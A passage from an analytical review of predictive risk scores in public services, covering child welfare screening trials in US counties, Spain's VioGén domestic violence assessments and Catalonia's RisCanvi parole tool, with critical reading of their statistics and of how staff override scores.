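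The supervisors looked up the score in these meetings, which may be why they liked it more. *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people's roles affected how useful they thought such tools were, as did the tools' complexity and communication within the agency.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

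The large western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced its tool on 16 December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the case management system, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study's data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 records. The county's model and Douglas County's each used 221,519 past records, with 460 facts about each record. The models may be closely related, but the published dates for those records are 2010 to 2014 for the western county and January 2015 to September 2016 for Douglas County.

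A simple comparison of the sessions would be misleading. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, but mornings may always have been stricter. A difference-in-differences design deals with this by comparing changes:

effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

With the county's figures, the effect is 11 percentage points minus the pre-launch gap between the sessions. If that gap was 15 points, the tool lowered the screen-in rate by 4 points, and if it was 8, the tool raised the rate by 3. This calculation is valid only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

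The researchers could not measure the earlier gap because their timestamps were too unreliable to tell morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. Their summary describes a difference-in-differences study of about 130,000 records, but they write in their discussion of limitations that they could not make such an estimate. Their main regressions use either 6,845 or about 22,800 records and rely on adjustments for the supervisor, the date and the details of the case, so they provide much weaker evidence than the summary suggests.

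The researchers conclude that the tool modestly reduced the share of low-risk reports that teams screened in, and moved some of the others from formal investigations to the less intrusive family assessments. The regressions support the first claim better than the second. After all adjustments, having the score available was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the screen-in rate for the two lowest of the tool's five risk categories. For the lowest category, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 1.

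Other regressions compare reports for which teams consulted the score with reports for which they did not. For the second-lowest category, the results depend heavily on the adjustments:

| Change when teams used the score, low-risk reports | No adjustments | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | −14 points | −9 points |
| Sent to formal investigation | −16 points | −1 point |
| Sent to informal assessment | +2 points | −8 points |

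In the unadjusted comparison, teams that used the score seem to have replaced some formal investigations with something milder, but after adjustment they seem mostly to have closed more reports that would have received an informal assessment. In the lowest score category, the share of reports sent to formal investigation was 6 percentage points higher when teams used the score, the opposite of what one would hope. These comparisons may also be skewed because the person leading the meeting chose whether to consult the score, and may have done so more often for certain kinds of cases.

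Haim and Vaithianathan also looked at whether the colours on the screen, which ran from green for very low risk to red for very high, affected decisions. They compared reports just above and just below each colour boundary, where the families should be nearly identical. Most boundaries made no difference, and reports just above the line between very low and low risk were even investigated less often than those just below it. But when the colour changed from orange to red, teams screened in more reports and chose formal investigation more often. As in Douglas County, teams reacted mostly to extreme scores.

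Vaithianathan has helped design such tools, which is a reason to check the paper's favourable claims against its tables. However, the effects it reports are small and fade, which is not what a developer would hope to find.

### Why the effects may have faded

According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the tool's effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. They give no month-by-month estimates, so it is unclear how fast or how far the effects declined.

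They suggest that screeners may have learned from the tool which histories carry a high risk, or may have learned to ignore it. Caseworkers signed up for sessions around their own schedules, so the same person could see scores in the morning and work without them in the afternoon. If people had learned from the tool, their afternoon decisions would improve too, and the difference between the sessions would shrink even though the tool was still helping. If they were ignoring the scores, the difference would shrink because morning teams had gone back to their old habits.

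The county's data could help distinguish the two explanations because they include a score for every report, even when no team saw it. Afternoon decisions should match the hidden scores better over time if people had learned from the tool, while morning decisions should match the displayed scores less well if they had lost interest. The researchers offer a third possibility, that the model became less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the Covid-19 pandemic.

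They see a dilemma for agencies, because staff may gradually stop using an optional tool, but making them follow it requires a rule. They suggest, as one option, screening in every high-risk report by default unless the team writes down why not. Allegheny County has a similar rule, and some of its staff said they had followed high scores against their own judgement. A default would make people use the score more, whether or not it was right.

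Small effects on decisions can still matter to families. Grimon and Mills found health benefits for children in another Colorado county whose teams also had the final say.

### Results from 121 counties

Agencies also use predictive models later, during an investigation, to help decide whether maltreatment took place. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) analysed more than a million investigations in 121 counties that had adopted such tools. The most widely used tool flags a child if the predicted chance of another confirmed case within 12 months is above 50 percent. The caseworker then usually has to go through the evidence in depth, and a supervisor reviews the file independently, so staff can't dismiss the flag with a remark as the Douglas County teams could.

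Eiermann compared investigations from after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from before, matching them by county and by the children's race, gender and history of maltreatment. Confirmations of maltreatment fell by only about 1 percent overall. They fell mainly among Black and Hispanic children and those at low risk, but rose among high-risk children, many of them from families on public assistance. Effects also differed between counties.

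Extra scrutiny of high-risk families could explain the rise in two ways. Caseworkers may have found real maltreatment they would otherwise have missed, or a flag may have made them more willing to confirm ambiguous allegations. Eiermann found no reduction in confirmed cases over the following 12 months, although one would expect a reduction if the tools had helped agencies protect these children. Eiermann adjusted for trends, funding and poverty, but the study compares each county only with its own past, so other changes around the same time could have affected the results.

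*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper that uses national data from 2010 to 2023, gives a very different account of how staff respond. It reports that after counties adopted screening algorithms, they investigated no more families than before but confirmed maltreatment in a substantially smaller share of cases. The paper attributes the drop to caseworkers who, under time pressure, follow the algorithm by default and stop analysing cases themselves. That could be true in some agencies, but a falling confirmation rate is weak evidence for it. The rate would also fall if screeners sent investigators to more families with a worrying history and a minor new allegation, as a tool that predicts long-term risk encourages them to do. National records contain the decisions but not the discussions behind them. In the discussions that researchers recorded in Douglas County, caseworkers seldom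 deferred to the score.

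## Two randomised trials: a large Colorado county and Northampton County

Haim and Vaithianathan give two conflicting comparisons for the large western county where morning teams saw scores. In one table, children were 3 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the score. In another, which covers fewer reports, they were 5 points more likely. Supervisors chose when to look at the score, so neither figure isolates its effect.

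A randomised trial can show whether giving staff a score changes outcomes, because chance decides which reports come with one. Two such trials, in Larimer County, Colorado, and Northampton County, Pennsylvania, found better average outcomes for children when staff had the score. They are the best evidence that these tools can help, but much weaker evidence that staff notice when a score is wrong.

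### How the Colorado trial worked

Grimon and Mills ran the Larimer County trial from November 2020 to March 2022. Three or four teams of about six people met each weekday morning to review new reports. When a household first appeared, the software randomly assigned its scores to be shown to teams or hidden, and the household was meant to keep that status if anyone reported it again. This let Grimon and Mills follow the same children for months. In Douglas County, a family reported twice could have a score shown for one report but not the other.

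Managers encouraged teams to use the score but did not require it. Teams wrote it in their notes in 73 percent of the decisions for which it was available, and some probably looked without writing it down. Grimon and Mills compare all the children assigned to each group, whether or not anyone looked at the score:

harm = a + b × (score available) + adjustment for siblings + chance variation

Here b is the effect of offering teams a score, which is the part an agency controls.

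The sibling adjustment accounts for a programming error. From March 2021, the software randomised each child with no mother on record separately, and showed the family's scores if any child was assigned to the group with scores. Three such siblings had a 1 in 8 chance of being in the group without scores, instead of 1 in 2. An earlier error had overwritten the status of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. They also excluded reports that never reached a regular team and children whose relatives were already in the trial. In all, they excluded about a third of the 6,852 children the software had scored and randomised, leaving 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

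### Fewer hospital visits

The main outcomes come from statewide hospital records. This is a strength because an agency's own records partly measure its own behaviour. An agency that investigates more will also confirm more maltreatment, but it has much less influence over how often a child breaks an arm. Grimon and Mills started counting outcomes 30 days after the report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old, untreated problem.

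They looked at six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. One visit can count in several rows.

| Visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
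| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six changes is significant on its own at the usual 0.05 threshold. All six are falls, but they are weaker evidence than six separate falls would be because the categories overlap.

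To combine the six counts, Grimon and Mills expressed each in standard deviations from the average for children without scores, took the mean, and rescaled it. This "harm index" gives a rare event, such as maltreatment recorded by a doctor, the same weight as a common one. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046), with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.10 to almost no change. For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than the others. Total hospital visits barely changed, so families do not seem to have just stopped taking their children to hospital.

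The improvement was greatest among the children who suffered most. Without scores, 1.5 percent of children fell into the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, and access to the score cut that share by 60 percent (p = 0.004). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the worst 1 percent contained only about 47 children. Their harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged about 6, the difference in their numbers between the two groups would be enough to produce the whole fall of 0.05.

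The average benefit may therefore come mostly from about 20 children who would otherwise have been hospitalised repeatedly. An estimate that depends on so few children could be quite different in a second trial, and so could the researchers' cost calculation. They estimate that preventing 20 cases of maltreatment saves the public at least $1.25 million, compared with a cost of about $280,000 for two years of the tool.

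Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on the agency's own outcomes. Children had 5 percent fewer new reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

### Choices that affected the estimates

The AEA RCT Registry, where economists file plans for their experiments, shows that Grimon and Mills added detailed hospital outcomes to the trial's entry on 22 September 2022. This was six months after the trial ended but before they received the data, so they could not have picked the listed outcomes to suit the results. However, the list included more than the six outcomes they combined into an index, and it did not mention an index.

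This matters for a result with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills acknowledge the gap and report several other ways to combine the outcomes, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. The weakest result, a 13 percent reduction in relevant visits, comes from the most intuitive measure, which counts each visit once. They object that this is almost the same as counting high-priority visits, because those far outnumber the other kinds. That is a fair reason to prefer the index, but the evidence for a benefit is still moderate.

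The paper also gives two figures for the fall in injuries, 29 percent in the abstract, dated January 2025, and 21 percent in the main table and conclusion. The 29 percent probably comes from children reported in the trial's first year, because the introduction pairs it with a fall of 0.06 in the harm index, which matches the result for that group. These children had more time to appear in hospital records, but the researchers had not planned to analyse them separately. The full sample's 21 percent is the safer figure, though its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent.

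An earlier version of the paper reported that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills now call this a statistical anomaly. The old sample included 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings, where staff did not use the tool. Any difference between the two groups of children in those meetings had to be due to chance, so it was right to leave them out. Without them, access to the score hardly changes the relation between scores and investigations. The earlier finding had a p-value of 0.098, and several results in the current version are not much stronger.

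### Results by race

Without scores, teams investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. With scores, the gap was 13 points smaller, but the 95 percent interval runs from 34 points smaller to 8 points larger.

The change came from children in the lower-scoring half, where the gap was 43 points without the score and 2 points with it. (The 43 is from the paper's regression table, although the figure in its text is 60.) In the higher-scoring half, the gap stayed at about 11 points. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led teams to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype.

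That is plausible, but the sample included only 170 Black children. When they are divided by score and by access to the tool, the smallest group has 23 children, perhaps from about ten families. The drop is not statistically significant in the researchers' preregistered analysis, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20, or when they add hospital records of race to the agency's records. Every version of the analysis points towards a smaller gap, but none gives a reliable estimate of its size.

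The results for health are even less certain. The gap in harm between Black and other children shrank by 62 percent, with a p-value of 0.546. For Hispanic children, girls and children in low-income families, the gaps shrank by 55 to 82 percent, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.17. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the four changes were highly significant when tested together, but the researchers traced that result to a problem with a software command and corrected it.

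### Why the teams may have decided better

Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families, than teams without it. If the score helped, it must have done so other than by guiding their choice of which families to investigate.

Grimon and Mills propose that the tool helped teams by summarising a family's history, which someone would otherwise have had to piece together from old records during the meeting. The team could then give more thought to information the model lacked, especially the new allegation.

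They express the idea in a simple model. A team sees m, a noisy signal of a child's true risk r, and makes its best estimate:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × m

γ = variance of r / (variance of r + variance of the noise)

γ ranges from near 0, when the signal is very noisy and the team relies on its idea of an average child, to near 1, when the signal is clear and the team relies on what it knows about the particular child. Suppose true risk and noise both have a variance of 1. Then γ is 0.5, and the variance of the team's errors is also 0.5. If the tool cuts the noise variance to 0.25, γ rises to 0.8 and the error variance falls to 0.2. The model assumes that the tool reduces noise, so it explains how the benefit could arise but is not evidence that it did.

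The evidence comes from comparing the children whose reports teams closed without investigating. Random assignment gave both groups the same average risk at the start, and teams investigated about 30 percent of children in each. If the children left without an investigation later came to less harm in the group with scores, those teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, though the 95 percent interval just includes zero.

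Teams with the score also seem to have made better choices about whom to investigate. Investigators found an injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent for teams without the score. The investigators had not been given the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries just by looking harder.

This explanation requires investigations to be quite effective. If all the benefit came from them, a fall in harm of 0.05 across all children would mean a fall of about 0.17 for each child investigated. That is more than a third of the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. An effect this large is possible if the extra benefit went to a few children in great danger, which fits the results for the worst-off 1 percent.

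### What the discussion notes add

Teams typed notes during their discussions, and Grimon and Mills used these notes to look for changes in what the teams discussed. They first used software to sort the notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics. Using only the topics, a statistical model predicted whether a team had access to the score slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55).

The researchers then counted how often teams used certain words. Teams mentioned siblings or custody in 63 percent of cases with the score and 59 percent without it (p = 0.059). They used words about time or urgency in 69 percent of cases with the score and 65 percent without it (p = 0.039).

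This is weak evidence that teams turned their attention to the present. The list of time words includes "new", "current" and "immediate", but also "past", "prior" and the abbreviation for "history", so a team that talked more about old reports would produce the same rise. The researchers had said in the registry that they were especially interested in words about the severity of the current allegation, such as signs of an injury, but the published counts do not isolate those words.

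The kinds of case that improved provide better support. Nearly all the reduction in harm was in complicated reports, such as those with notes containing a question mark or words like "unclear", or those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. A summary of the history should help most when there is a lot to take in. But children in complicated cases also came to more harm without the tool, which left more room for improvement.

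A simpler explanation is that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores, the team looked for a score but found none because of a temporary fault. These children fared about as well as the comparison group, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a benefit as large as the main one. The original plan had two more groups, in which teams would have seen an explanation of the risk factors either with the score or instead of it. Those groups could have helped separate the effect of the number from that of the information behind it, but the agency asked the researchers to drop them.

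### What the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated the result of such a rule from the children whose scores teams had not seen. They supposed that the algorithm would investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share as the teams investigated. Each child then falls into one of four groups:

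| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close the report |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team closed the report | Assume a visit would have reduced harm by R | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right is deliberately generous. It means that the algorithm never hurts a child by cancelling an investigation. For the bottom left, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values for R:

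harm under the algorithm = the larger of (observed harm − R) and the lowest possible harm

The lower limit matters because more than half of the children had no hospital visits of any kind after the report, and so could not have had fewer.

Even with these advantages, the algorithm did not clearly beat the teams that had the score. If a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, the teams did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm's figure is a best case, so its real performance would probably have been worse. The same exercise suggests following the algorithm would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did.

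This algorithm was bound to do poorly on its own because it does not use information from the call. The comparison therefore shows the value of people who have heard the allegation. Grimon and Mills did not test a model that also used the allegation, which might do better.

The researchers also considered a rule like Allegheny County's mandatory flag. To judge whether it would help, they looked at children with a score of 20 whose reports teams had closed. These children went on to suffer almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average if the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 more if it had (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams that saw the score had already found most of the endangered children in this group, so forcing them to investigate the rest would achieve little.

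This test assumes that children with little later harm would have gained little from a visit. The assumption is reasonable for injuries but less so for neglect that never leads to hospital care. The test also relies on few children, with fewer than 100 behind each figure if about a twentieth of the sample scored 20.

### Deciding in a group

The Larimer County teams had to agree unanimously, which may have made them better at using the score. One person usually looked up a source while another took notes, and several people heard the score at once. If the score was misleading, a colleague who knew the family could explain why. Anyone who wanted to close a report that scored 20 had to persuade the others.

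Grimon and Mills cite research in which groups made better and fairer decisions with AI advice than individuals did. In their own data, the benefit seemed larger for larger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On some measures, larger teams did more to narrow the gaps between groups of children. These patterns are weak evidence because the trial did not randomise team size and most teams had four to six members. The trial also included no screeners working alone for comparison.

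Group review also doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge a score. Douglas County's teams never questioned a score that matched their own decision, and requiring members to agree can put pressure on the one person with doubts. Group review works as a safeguard only if someone raises a relevant fact and the others let it change the outcome.

### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score along with the usual case records.

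Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Their abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or margins of error, so it does not show whether the benefits were large or how big an increase in racial disparities the study could have missed.

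In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron said the score nudged staff to pay attention to a family, but "not in any prescriptive way". Staff still intervened more where the score was high. Staff in Larimer County did not, so the two tools may have helped for different reasons.

The rise in placements is harder to interpret than the fall in hospital visits in Colorado. The county's model predicts placement, so if staff place more children because of its predictions, those predictions will look more accurate whether or not the children needed to leave home.

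The fall in later reports is a better sign, but some of it could come from children being in foster care, and so no longer living with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Some could also come from families getting useful help. Telling these apart would require knowing how children who stayed at home fared, or having an outside measure such as injuries. The source of a report can matter too. In Larimer County, new reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent while those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, though neither change was statistically significant.

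### Better averages and uncorrected errors

A tool can improve average outcomes even if staff never catch any of its mistakes. Suppose that a share q of its scores is misleading. A sound score brings an average gain of g, a misleading one does damage l if staff follow it, and staff resist a share r of the misleading ones. The average benefit is then:

(1 − q) × g − q × (1 − r) × l

A trial could find the same average benefit in two offices even if only one had working oversight. In a hypothetical pair of offices, a tenth of the scores are misleading, and following one does 3 units of damage. The first office has no working oversight, and staff follow every misleading score. A sound score brings a gain of 1 there, so the average benefit is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. In the second office, a sound score brings a gain of only 0.7, but staff resist nine in ten of the misleading ones, so the average benefit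 is 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.6.

The trials in Larimer and Northampton counties measured this overall benefit, but neither set out to identify faulty scores and record what staff did with them. The closest evidence is from the Larimer County children who scored 20. Teams with the score were better at telling which of these children they could safely leave alone, so they were not following it blindly. But these scores were not faulty, so the teams were adding what they knew to a sound forecast.

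In the researchers' model, noise is random and averages out to zero, so the model does not cover faults like Allegheny County's false zeros, which mostly push scores down. A team that had learned to trust the summary might spend less time on the old records that would have exposed such a mistake.

The Colorado trial could also detect least among children with low scores. In one test, Grimon and Mills checked whether teams with the score investigated more of the children who had recently been to hospital. They could do this only for scores of 16 to 20, because too few children with lower scores had come to harm.

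Agencies may be most tempted to cut back review for families with low scores. During a trial run in Northampton County, front-line screeners did not see the score, according to the local news report *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*. When they decided to close a report, their supervisor ran it through the tool, and if the score was 8 or lower, the supervisor did not have to read the file. The arrangement in the randomised evaluation may have been different. Skipping the file saves time and may be sensible on average, since a child in the lowest risk band had only about a 1 percent chance of entering care within a year. But if a database fault gave a family a 3 instead of a 17, the supervisor would not have to open the file that showed the error.

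## Spain's VioGén: police who may raise a domestic violence score but seldom do

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. The child welfare tools described so far calculate scores from existing agency records, but VioGén uses a questionnaire that an officer fills in after the woman reports the man. The software converts the answers into a risk level, which the officer can raise but not lower. According to a widely quoted figure, officers leave it unchanged about 95 percent of the time.

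### From the police interview to a risk level

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the ministry order that sets the current rules.

The ministry's guide for officers, *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), explains the 35 questions in the version used from 2019 to 2025. They cover past violence, the abuser, the woman's vulnerabilities, her children and aggravating circumstances. For example, they ask whether he has used a weapon, whether he has had suicidal thoughts, and whether she has told him in the past six months that she wants to leave. The officer marks each answer as yes, no or not known. Under the current rules,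 the woman never fills in the form herself, and the officer should try to check her account with witnesses, relatives and documents.

Each "yes" adds a fixed number of points, with more for facts that better predicted new attacks in past cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A total of up to 9.4 points meant "not appreciated" risk, which English-language reports usually translate as "negligible". A total of up to 21.9 meant low risk, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and above 45.3 extreme.

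In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, which checks the cases of women at the three lowest risk levels for warning signs of homicide and raises some to medium or high. The software therefore makes some of the upward corrections that would otherwise be left to officers.

The developers chose the cut-offs partly to match the protection that police had the resources to provide. The share of active cases rated medium or above rose from 6 percent in 2015 to 13 percent in 2021, which does not look like a fixed quota. Eticas therefore goes too far in concluding that the system gives out only as many extreme ratings as there is money for.

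Since June 2025 there have been four levels:

| Level | Routine reassessment within | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force | A personal safety plan, which women at every level receive |
| Medium | 30 days | Occasional patrols near her home, workplace and children's school |
| High | 7 days | Frequent random surveillance of the abuser, and a request to prosecutors for electronic tracking |
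| Extreme | 72 hours | Permanent police protection in person |

### What the 95 percent figure counts

The many sources that give this figure may all rely on one measurement. Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also cite a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cites Eticas. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes the figure to Spanish officials, who may have had newer data or been repeating the old number. If the figure dates from 2014, it is older than the H-scale.

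Even if the figure is still accurate, it does not show that officers defer to the software. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can raise the risk level without an override by how they fill in the form, for instance by marking "yes" for extreme jealousy when a colleague would have marked "not known". Because the result partly reflects the officer's own judgement, we should expect the officer to usually agree with it.

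The one-way rule also hides disagreement. A Spanish officer who thinks a level is too high has to keep it, and the case counts among the 95 percent left unchanged. In Allegheny County, staff could screen out a flagged report with a supervisor's approval. Spain's current rules also let officers raise a level only for signs of danger that the form does not cover, so they can't raise it because of a knife or a death threat, which the form already includes.

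We would also need to know whether officers raised the right cases, as with any override rate. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that researchers have not systematically studied how VioGén influences police or courts.

There is still good reason to suspect that officers accept some risk levels they should question. The military police in Seville receive about 20 new cases a day, according to a commander there, and a police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Each level comes with compulsory measures, so an officer who raises one gives colleagues more work, up to guarding someone day and night. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic added to their workload.

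Responsibility also affects whether officers raise a score. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police work, said the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. An officer who leaves a low level alone can point to the software if something goes wrong, whereas raising it is a personal decision that uses up scarce protection.

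### Errors that start in the interview

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. An officer answered the 35 questions, the software rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble told The New York Times that police never interviewed them.

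Raising the level at the end could have helped, but the officer had a better chance to catch the error earlier, while gathering the facts. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received a low rating because she was afraid and ashamed to tell village police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the VioGén process, and more than 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, straight after an attack. About a third never learned their risk level, so they could not have objected to it. Eticas found these women through a survivors' network and does not claim that they are typical.

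A judge deciding on a restraining order can correct a mistaken VioGén rating, but may also rely on it and repeat the mistake. In 2016 the software rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won a case against the state in 2020. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low ratings, because VioGén is only one factor she considers.

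### Deaths after a low rating

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. Police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén, and nobody had reported the abuse of the others. The ministry would not release the 247 risk levels, so The New York Times searched reports by a judicial agency and found them for 98 of the women, 55 of whom had been rated negligible or low risk.

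That is 56 percent, whereas 94 percent of all active cases in 2015 and 83 percent in 2024 had a low or negligible rating. If the levels were unrelated to the danger, we would expect roughly 81 to 92 of the 98 women to have had one of these ratings. The levels therefore seem to be informative, perhaps more than this comparison suggests, because police protection could have prevented some deaths among women with higher ratings. On the other hand, the 98 women may not be typical of the 247.

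Eticas also reports a figure of 56 percent, but it measures something else. Of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after a report to police, 71 had no protection order. Eticas treats these as cases that VioGén had rated too low, but judges issue protection orders, and the court data Eticas used did not include risk levels. The BBC later wrote that those of the 71 who were in VioGén had negligible or medium ratings, but the audit's data cannot show this. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas did not have VioGén's data. His objection is fair for this count, though the ministry had turned down Eticas' offer of a free, confidential internal audit.

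The ministry also argues that homicide is too rare to predict well. About 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed, or 3 in 10,000. The developers' own test of the H-scale supports this argument. According to the figures Eticas quotes, the scale flagged 84 percent of homicide cases and 40 percent of the others, and 19 percent of the flagged cases were homicides. For all three numbers to be right, about a tenth of the test cases must have been homicides. With the same accuracy among all the women in VioGén, the chance that a flagged woman is killed would be:

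0.84 × 0.0003 / (0.84 × 0.0003 + 0.40 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,600. An officer trying to identify the women in mortal danger among everyone with a low rating would face much the same problem. Some of the 55 ratings may therefore have been reasonable estimates at the time. Others, like Hemid's, came from a poor interview.

New attacks are far more common than homicides, so they are a better test of the risk levels. According to the ministry, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The levels rank these two groups correctly, but most people would not call a 14 percent risk "low".

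### The ministry's evidence that VioGén works

According to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40 percent of cases to 15 percent after 2007. López-Ossorio says there would be more violence and more killings without VioGén. He may be right, but the figures cannot separate the system's effect from that of other changes in law and policing over those years. There is no comparison group, and González-Prieto and colleagues, whom Eticas cites, consider creating one legally and ethically impossible.

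The developers also tested the questionnaire directly, using 60 percent of 3,907 cases from late 2015 to set the points and the rest to check the result. Follow-up lasted only five to seven months, ending in April 2016. For the later H-scale they report an AUC of 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.76 of the American county models. Medina told The Markup that published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, but critics object that the researchers work on the tool with the government. The studies measure how well the form predicts violence but don't test whether officers improve on its predictions.

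### The 2025 version

The ministry announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new rules took effect on 30 June. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers must now enter more information, and agencies can more easily share what they know.

The most visible change is that the "not appreciated" level has gone. Women who would have had that rating now count as low risk. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledges that the old name fitted badly with the serious attacks that sometimes followed. Removing this misleading label does not in itself protect anyone.

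Officers must tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, in a way that leaves a legal record. This change may be more useful for catching errors, because a woman who is told that the form shows no threats can correct it. Parents in Allegheny County cannot do this with their family's score. Police must also add a detailed report to the system after every homicide or attempted homicide, so that the ministry can look for what the assessment missed.

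Under the order, the officer makes the final decision but can still only raise the risk level, not lower it. The figures on overrides and deaths all come from the old version, so they do not show whether officers now raise levels more often.

Natalia Morlas, who leads the victims' group Somos Más, welcomed the changes but said a victim "has to be treated by people, not by machines". Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, wanted VioGén to draw on health and education records as well. Those records could have included what the staff at Hemid's school had noticed. Using them would also make the risk level depend more on databases, where an officer would find errors harder to spot than on the form.

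### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend or become violent, and its results inform parole decisions. The full version has 43 items, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

Critics often mention RisCanvi alongside VioGén as a tool that staff rarely question, but the evidence for this is weaker than for VioGén. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offense* reports that staff seem to accept the result by default in most cases, but this is an impression, not an override rate. Martínez Cristóbal argues in a legal and sociological article on both systems that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement.

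Staff may also accept the tool's results because the results are reasonable. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. Fear of blame could lead staff to choose a stricter rating, which protects them if a released prisoner commits a crime, or to keep the tool's rating so they can say they followed it.

Published figures on RisCanvi's errors are easy to misread. Eticas reports that 42.7 percent of prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. AlgorithmWatch reports a specificity of 57 percent, meaning that 43 percent of prisoners who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk. These are probably the same number described in two ways, but which description is correct matters to anyone deciding whether to override a rating. If 200 of 1,000 prisoners reoffended, then at the 77 percent sensitivity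 AlgorithmWatch reports, the tool would rate 154 of them medium or high risk, along with 344 of the other 800. About 69 percent of the prisoners with such a rating would then not reoffend.

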